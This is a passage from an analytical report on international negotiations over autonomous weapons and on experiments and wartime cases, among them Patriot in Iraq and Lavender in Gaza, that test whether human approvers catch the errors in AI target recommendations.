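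In the United Nations transcript, he also explained that the new phrase "specific group of targets" means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. A weapon that chooses for itself within a class of targets is still covered. The phrase closely follows the American idea of a specific target group and has the same weakness, since it doesn't settle what happens once the tanks have scattered.

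### The three reported deletions

According to the Post, the two governments had states remove requirements for predictable and reliable operation, ethical considerations, and human review of targets that AI had identified. The evidence is stronger for some of these removals than for others.

Human Rights Watch confirms that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. None of the four words was in the December draft, so states lost wording they had added during 2026, not wording they had provisionally accepted for years. According to in den Bosch, the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That requirement is useful but weaker, because a commander could fully understand an unreliable weapon, such as a drone that picks the wrong vehicle one time in ten.

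Human Rights Watch also confirms that the reference to ethical considerations was deleted. The deletion probably matters little in practice, since "due regard" would have been almost impossible to test. But the deleted phrase came closest to the dignity argument.

The claim about human review is the most serious and the hardest to confirm. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the deleted clause as a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch does not include such a clause in its list of deletions, so the claim rests on the Post's sources and documents. The December draft did not require a person to review each target. Its closest measure called for a human to assess the legal obligations, which a commander could do before launch for everything the weapon might hit.

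A requirement to review every target just before a strike would have been a very large step, because it would have prohibited using these weapons to attack without an operator's intervention, as they are able to do. A compromise draft that several governments had already called acceptable seems unlikely to have gone so far. The deleted clause may well have been a version of the human legal assessment, which is less important than review of each target but still matters a good deal. It would have specified a task that a person had to perform, whereas "control" can mean almost anything. In den Bosch said afterwards that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, so the general statement kept some detail.

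### What "control and human judgment" commits states to

The statement that survived goes further than the 2019 principles, in which states called for "interaction" between people and machines. States now accept that control and human judgement are necessary to use these weapons lawfully. The United States accepted the word "control", which it avoids in its own directive.

The order of the words has changed, however. "Human" naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it clearly covers only the judgement in "control and human judgment", the wording that Türkiye's delegate used on the final day and that Britain had favoured. Human Rights Watch paraphrases the report as requiring human control, which is the more natural reading of the text as a whole. But Russia has written elsewhere that an "upper-level control system" could intervene, and a Russian lawyer could cite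 the new order to argue that the control need not be human.

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye also put on record its interpretation that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is hard to dispute, since even the December draft did not require such control. The first matters more because, if the references add nothing to existing law, a government that already considers its drones lawful has no reason to change how it uses them.

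The removal of references to design and development leaves a mismatch with American policy, because the Pentagon's clause on human judgement is a duty about design, while the Geneva report is mainly about use. If an engineer leaves out the stop button, the commander cannot stop an attack, and a rule that addresses only the commander comes too late to change that. Legal reviews could still catch the problem, but each state conducts its own reviews.

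### The arguments for and against the changes

The American delegate called the remaining work "a technical exercise" and said that the text should state legal principles correctly and make clear when something was not a legal principle. He also pointed out that states belong to different treaties. This is a real difficulty because the United States and Türkiye have not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and neither wants a consensus text to suggest that the protocol's rules bind them. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on predictability as agreed terms in IHL.

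Russia repeated its established position that existing law is enough and that states should choose the form of human control.

The legal argument justifies careful wording better than it justifies deletion. The group had a mandate to formulate "other possible measures" as well as elements of an instrument, and the December draft used "should" for many of them. Portugal's delegate reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty or codifying law. A sentence recommending reliable weapons would not have misstated the law, because it would have been only a recommendation. According to Xinhua's summary, the Post also found that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble what the diplomats deleted. American officials apparently objected less to the ideas than to letting other governments use them as a standard.

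States also have reasons to resist that. A recommendation they repeat for ten years can start to look like an obligation, and a government that takes such texts seriously may feel more constrained than one that signs and ignores them. These are objections to being bound rather than concerns about legal precision.

Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. That is true of weak rules in general, but the deleted words alone would not have prevented it, because the report is not binding. Her organisation described the report as significantly watered down but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations, which 76 states now supported. Seventy of those states were parties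 to the CCW, a majority of its members.

### The November conference

The parties' review conference, held every five years, had to decide what the group would do next. It already had two proposals for treaty talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States preferred a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in November.

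Meanwhile, on 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in New York. A year earlier, 156 had backed one that stressed the urgent need for the CCW to act, though Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it "a modest approach" that did not prejudge the Geneva group's outcome. A country can vote for such a resolution without wanting a treaty, so the vote does not measure support for a ban. These resolutions are also only recommendations, but because no state has a veto in the Assembly, the votes show roughly what a majority would do if it could.

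The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and a dozen states wanted the faster timetable.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, the draft mandate listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. By about two on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected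 to that phrase and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text no longer contained "negotiate" or the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions.

The parties agreed on 21 November that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two years to do it, The Science Diplomat reported, and the parties have not decided whether the result will be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the process non-committal and says that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition.

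A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the finished treaty. That mandate specified a convention, however, whereas the one from November specifies only an instrument. The requirement to proceed "by consensus" is a more serious problem. Even if the experts drafted strict rules on human judgement with the support of more than a hundred states, a single objection in 2028 could reduce them to a declaration or to nothing.

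States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW. They did this with anti-personnel mines, completing a ban in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could ban targeting people or require targets to be reviewed, but it would probably start without the governments whose drones prompted it.

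## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

A rule that a person must approve every target, whether in a treaty or in an army's own orders, protects people only if the approvers catch some of the software's mistakes. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Several research teams have tested how people decide when a machine, or something they take for one, gives them advice about a target. The results conflict in places, but the conflicts help show when an approver is likely to make a difference.

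### Two errors and the opposite mistake

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the approver acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a crane lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, she misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, she may never look at the farmhouse beside a real launcher, and so miss the family inside.

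Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because a commander can't compare a recommendation with alternatives the software has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who gives one recommended target too much weight, although he can see others, with software that narrows the choice before he knows he has one.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine, so an approver who distrusts the software is not always safer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

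### Random advice about whom to kill

The most alarming results come from two simulations of drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants completed twelve rounds. In each round, they saw eight grey images in a row, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

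The robot introduced itself as fallible. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the 135 people tested in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 people tested online did so in 67.3 per cent. When it agreed, almost everybody kept their first answer.

The robot's random advice made people much worse at the task. In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Accuracy fell so far because people's first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

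The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, people reversed their decisions 65.1 per cent of the time with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, and 67.9 per cent of the time with an expressive humanoid. Targeting software has no face, so this makes the result more relevant to it.

When the robot disagreed, participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies". They were also more likely to keep an answer when they felt sure. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

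This was a memory test, and participants could not use the reappearing image to check whether they had remembered correctly. Someone who is half sure, and who thinks the adviser is competent, can reasonably change her answer. A military analyst, by contrast, can usually look for more evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real procedures for identifying threats, and that researchers should test soldiers. Still, the experiments show how little a reviewer may contribute if she has nothing on the screen to check the recommendation against.

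### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, reports a much larger experiment in which people could check advice against what they saw. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

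The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. For comparison, some rounds included no advice.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with Holbrook's because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the person. The advice was right about half the time, so not every change was a mistake, and the experiment measures influence better than error.

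The most useful finding is that a little knowledge of AI seems to go with more reliance on it. The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for someone at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for someone with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for someone at the top. People also changed their answers more often if they had done badly in the practice rounds, or when the aircraft was harder to see.

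People changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was said to be well tested, but followed the AI more when the adviser was said to be still in testing. So they did not simply prefer machines, and some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague who seems to know better.

Horowitz and Kahn's later work with cadets suggests that the public differs from military personnel on this task, though they had earlier seen no reason to expect a difference.

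### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft was clear enough to identify, the paper's model predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice and an identifiable aircraft, including those where the advice was right.

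The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures seem to include people who had no reason to change their answer, which would make them weaker evidence of aversion than they appear. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The paper counts 516 trials, which is too close to that total for it to have excluded the rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The authors also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

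The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the young members of the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the cadets may also have been more motivated, and they took the test three years after the public did. None of the cadets was tired, frightened or responsible for a real aircraft.

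Australian researchers used a more realistic task and found no effect. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 trainee officers operated a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds in which a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera, approached or passed friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Participants were allowed to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

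Neither correct nor incorrect software labels detectably changed whether participants fired. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The result is still evidence against the idea that soldiers will believe any label on a screen, since a trainee who can see that a man is holding a camera apparently does not need software to identify it.

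The largest experiment with military participants found that they trusted the machine less than people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information removed the difference.

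This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to software, which Shereshevsky points out legal scholars often make without testing. But a comparison between two sources does not show whether people scrutinise either of them. If officers approved 90 per cent of the targets nominated by analysts and 80 per cent of those nominated by software, they would be averse to the software by this measure but could still be approving most of its mistakes. Participants also knew that nobody would die. Shereshevsky himself calls this a single study with clear limitations.

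Advisers still seem to sway people who have worked with them for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in simulated operations. Afterwards the cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, even though this meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

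The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets were not necessarily making a mistake. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The result suggests that advice can easily change people's moral judgements as well as their identifications, and that a human adviser can change them about as much as a robot can.

The experiments suggest that deference depends heavily on whether people can check the advice themselves. Participants deferred most when they had only a fading memory to rely on, and showed no detectable deference when they could watch a stranger on video. Many real targeting decisions are closer to the memory test. For example, if software infers from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group, the approver cannot confirm this by looking at a photograph of him.

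None of these studies appears to have tested an officer who can question a language model about a target. Their advisers mostly gave a verdict, a label or a short recommendation. A language model could answer an objection with a fluent argument, which might expose a weak nomination or make it sound better than it is. The experiments also barely test whether people miss things the adviser has not raised. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect such omissions, because participants had no chance to correct them.

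### A thousand targets and two reviewers

Even a modest difference in how reviewers behave matters when the software nominates many targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system nominates 1,000 targets in a day and 100 of them are wrong. A hasty reviewer and a careful reviewer each check the whole list.

| | Hasty reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
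| Right targets rejected | 18 of 900 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Targets approved | 962 | 830 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 80 (8.3%) | 20 (2.4%) |

Without any reviewer, 10 per cent of the strikes would hit a wrong target. The hasty reviewer prevents twenty of these wrong strikes, which reduces the rate to 8.3 per cent. An official could accurately say that a person was in the loop and approved each target, whether the reviewer was the hasty one or her careful colleague.

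The careful reviewer stops 60 more wrong strikes than the other reviewer, but he also rejects 72 more real targets. He turns down 90 real targets in all, more than half of his 170 rejections, and a commander who later learns this may tell him to be less strict. That would be a terrible instruction if the 60 wrong targets are inhabited houses, but it may be reasonable if they are empty sheds.

A reviewer's approval rate does not measure how careful she is. The hasty reviewer approves 96 per cent of the nominations, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if the software were wrong once in a hundred nominations. Telling them apart requires knowing how many of the wrong nominations each one caught. The calculation also leaves out errors of omission, such as when the target is correct but neither the software nor the reviewer notices a family next to it.

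### Minutes per target

Careful review takes time. If five reviewers are on duty at every moment of the day, they have 5 × 24 × 60 = 7,200 minutes a day between them, or 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. This assumes that one person reviews each target and that reviewers spend no time eating, consulting colleagues or waiting for files to load.

| Targets nominated in 24 hours | Average time per target with five reviewers |
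|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 500 | 14.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1.4 minutes |

The row for 500 targets matches the average pace of the American strikes on Iran described earlier, although the number of reviewers here is invented. Software can gather files and draw maps in seconds, but it does not make a person read the files any faster. To give each of 1,000 targets a day half an hour, an army would need about 21 reviewers at any one time, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Employing them would reduce the savings that make the software attractive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

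More time does not guarantee a better decision. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Extra time helps when the reviewer can use it to find evidence that does not come from the software being checked.

The number of targets also affects what a reviewer is likely to consider. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require an army to attack all of them. Shereshevsky argues that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything the law allowed. To illustrate, he compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day. Officers working at the slower rate have to consider which targets are worth attacking, while a reviewer at the faster rate may have time only to check that each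 one is lawful. The result could be much more destruction even if every strike is lawful. This is a theoretical argument, and he accepts that armies in a bitter urban war might cause similar destruction without the software. One remedy he discusses is to presume that a strike is illegal if software helped to plan it and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Training

Armies usually promise training, and the West Point results are the best evidence here that it helps. But Kahn and colleagues only suggest that training explains the cadets' better performance. They compared two groups that already differed, rather than training one group and not the other.

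In the nine-country survey, a moderate background in AI was correlated with greater reliance on it. The survey does not show that the background causes the reliance, but if it does, a half-day introduction could lead sceptics to trust the software without teaching them when it fails. Short courses should be tested for this risk.

Experience with a system can also impair a person's judgement. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of errors after the researchers took it away. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen the software get 300 targets right in a row may fail to notice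 if the next one is wrong.

This suggests that exercises should include many wrong recommendations, with immediate feedback so that reviewers learn to recognise the mistakes. That seems sensible, though none of these experiments tested it. Training also cannot help reviewers who are under orders to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the fault lies with whoever wrote the army's procedures.

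### Showing uncertainty

A system that shows how uncertain each identification is could help reviewers use their time better. With 7,200 minutes for 1,000 targets, they could spend two minutes on each of 900 apparently clear cases and 54 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful ones. But this works only if the mistakes are among the doubtful cases, because a school misidentified with high confidence would get only two minutes of review.

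The closest evidence comes from how the researchers described the adviser's testing. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. This is encouraging, because cadets who ignore such information could not benefit from it. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were trusting a false claim about reliability, as a soldier might trust a manufacturer's claims. The descriptions also applied to the adviser in general, so cadets could not learn from them how doubtful a particular identification was.

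Explanations may help more than a score. In the Israeli experiment, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. But explanations could also make people more willing to approve every target, including the wrong ones. An army that adds them should therefore measure whether reviewers reject more of the wrong targets, not only whether they feel more comfortable with the system. An explanation that includes the original photograph or intercepted call gives the reviewer something to check, which a list of reasons for a score may not.

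### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to require reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook's participants, the people in the aircraft experiments and the cadets with robot advisers all did this, and many still changed their answers. But none of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so people might have deferred even more without the initial judgement.

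Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only to people who ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

If targeting software nominated every picture on the screen, the reviewer already knows its assessment before she records her own. To hide that assessment, the army would have to mix in pictures of places the software had not nominated, which would use up some of the 7.2 minutes.

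A recorded first judgement is still useful because it shows where the person and the machine disagreed. The army could then require new evidence before anyone changes "civilian" to "enemy" on the software's advice, but freely allow changes from "enemy" to "civilian".

### A second reviewer

None of these experiments tested adding a second reviewer, though in principle the benefit could be large. If two careful reviewers each judged all 1,000 targets independently and a strike needed both approvals, 4 of the 100 wrong targets would get through instead of 20, but the army would also lose 171 of the 900 real targets. Two hasty reviewers would let through 64 wrong targets instead of 80, a small improvement for twice the work.

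These figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both look at the same blurred picture with the same label. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved the target may also defer to that colleague, as well as to the machine. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often on the advice of a well-tested human analyst, and the cadets in Tossell's study followed human and robot advisers about equally.

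A second review is therefore more promising if the second reviewer does not know the first verdict and has evidence from another source, such as a different sensor or a recent report from the ground. But if the same five people have to review everything twice, the average time per review falls from 7.2 minutes to 3.6, and the careful reviewer may start to behave like the hasty one.

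## What human approval amounted to in wars

Long before the current software existed, people were approving targets that machines had identified. For a few wars, investigators or soldiers have described what that approval involved. The evidence is best for the oldest case, an air-defence system, and thinner for the newest ones.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen on their own side.

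Officials promised that air-defence systems operated under "positive human control". According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), nobody had ever clearly defined this, and officials would say the requirement was met even if it meant little more than a "warm body" at the controls. Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and assessed its failures after the invasion. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

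The battery crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, concludes that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft nearby, because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

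The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and they could have refused. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The classification criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

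US Central Command found that the crew who shot down a Tornado jet, killing two men, had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had done what the Army had taught them to do.

Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The shot had needed a human decision, but the officer who made it did not realise he was approving an attack.

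According to Central Command's summary, as reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became "increasingly confident" as their reports matched. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley thinks there was only radar interference, with no missile track to confirm, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while looking for a target that did not exist. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Central Command is right, the case shows the weakness of a second reviewer who relies on the same kind of evidence as the first.

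An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters, on the grounds that he could still have stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. The panel also found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, crews faced those nine missiles over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

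A system that is nearly always right can still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it made only eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against aircraft, so 18 per cent of the things it attacked were friendly. An operator therefore had good reason to doubt anything the screen showed as a missile, even though Patriot almost never mistook an aircraft for one.

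This evidence is unusually strong. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, and official bodies published findings that embarrassed their own side. However, the Defense Science Board's full report remains classified, and the Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

Officials had known about much of this beforehand. The electronic identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a paper he drafted in 1992. An Army briefing after the shootdowns recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that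 training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Patriot crews had to decide within a minute because they thought a missile was about to hit them. The Israeli officers faced no such deadline but, according to six of them, approved the bombing of suspected militants at home after a check that took seconds.

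Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, is an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. It describes Lavender as software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned from data on known militants and looked for people with similar features. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

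In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF said that analysts must examine each target independently, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It also said that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

#### What the officers say they checked

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Abraham reports that the army then approved the use of Lavender's lists for junior militants. From then on, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the armed groups had no women. They did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked the target.

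A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval. After he approved a target, civilian deaths were still estimated before the strike.

B. had slightly more say than the man who presses a button whenever a light comes on, because he could refuse if he heard a woman's voice. But this check did not protect a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. B. thought the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The software also marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name.

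The officers apparently had more freedom to add targets than reasons to reject them. One said he had added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's house.

Spending twenty seconds per target was a choice, because checking the whole list properly would have been laborious but possible. At half an hour each, 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in a little over three weeks. One officer defended the shortcut by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time. That explanation was candid about priorities, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to examine every target independently.

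#### What the 10 per cent means

The alleged error rate of one in ten comes from a sample of the people selected as targets, not all of whom were bombed. It therefore doesn't establish that one target in ten was an innocent person whom the army killed, though people often quote it that way. The rate measures whether those selected were affiliated with Hamas, and some of those affiliated may not have been fighters. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he didn't consider militants.

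The real error rate could also have been much higher on some days, because officers changed the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose, with invented figures, that the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 9,000 militants and the next 10,000 include 6,000. A sample from the first group would show 90 per cent accuracy. If officers then lowered the threshold to include both groups, accuracy would fall to 75 per cent, and the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 1,000 to 5,000. The army could keep quoting 90 per cent unless somebody checked a new sample.

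Pressure for targets also came from above. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The army said it had struck 15,000 by 10 November, 35 days into the war, or more than 400 a day. That figure covers all kinds of targets, so it doesn't show how many came from Lavender.

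Ben Daniel argues that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The reported exchange partly supports him, since it suggests that a shortage of approved targets was holding the army back. But Netanyahu also reportedly said, "I don't care about targets," and told the army to bring down buildings, so his government might have bombed even without a target list.

#### Civilians the rules allowed officers to kill

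In many of the deaths in Abraham's report, the army had identified the target correctly. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For some senior commanders it accepted more than 100. Three said that, to save more expensive weapons, the army attacked the junior militants Lavender had marked only with unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house. Under the rules these sources described, an officer could correctly identify a militant at home with ten relatives and approve a strike that killed all eleven.

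The IDF contradicts this, stating that it assessed each strike separately. A fixed limit can be compatible with individual assessment if it is only a ceiling and a commander still weighs each case below it, but the officers say nobody weighed individual cases.

#### How good the evidence is, and what has emerged since

The six sources who spoke to Abraham had first-hand knowledge, but they were anonymous and did not agree on everything. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that permissive limits on civilian deaths applied for most of the time he served. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, so it is not an average for the army. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge these claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

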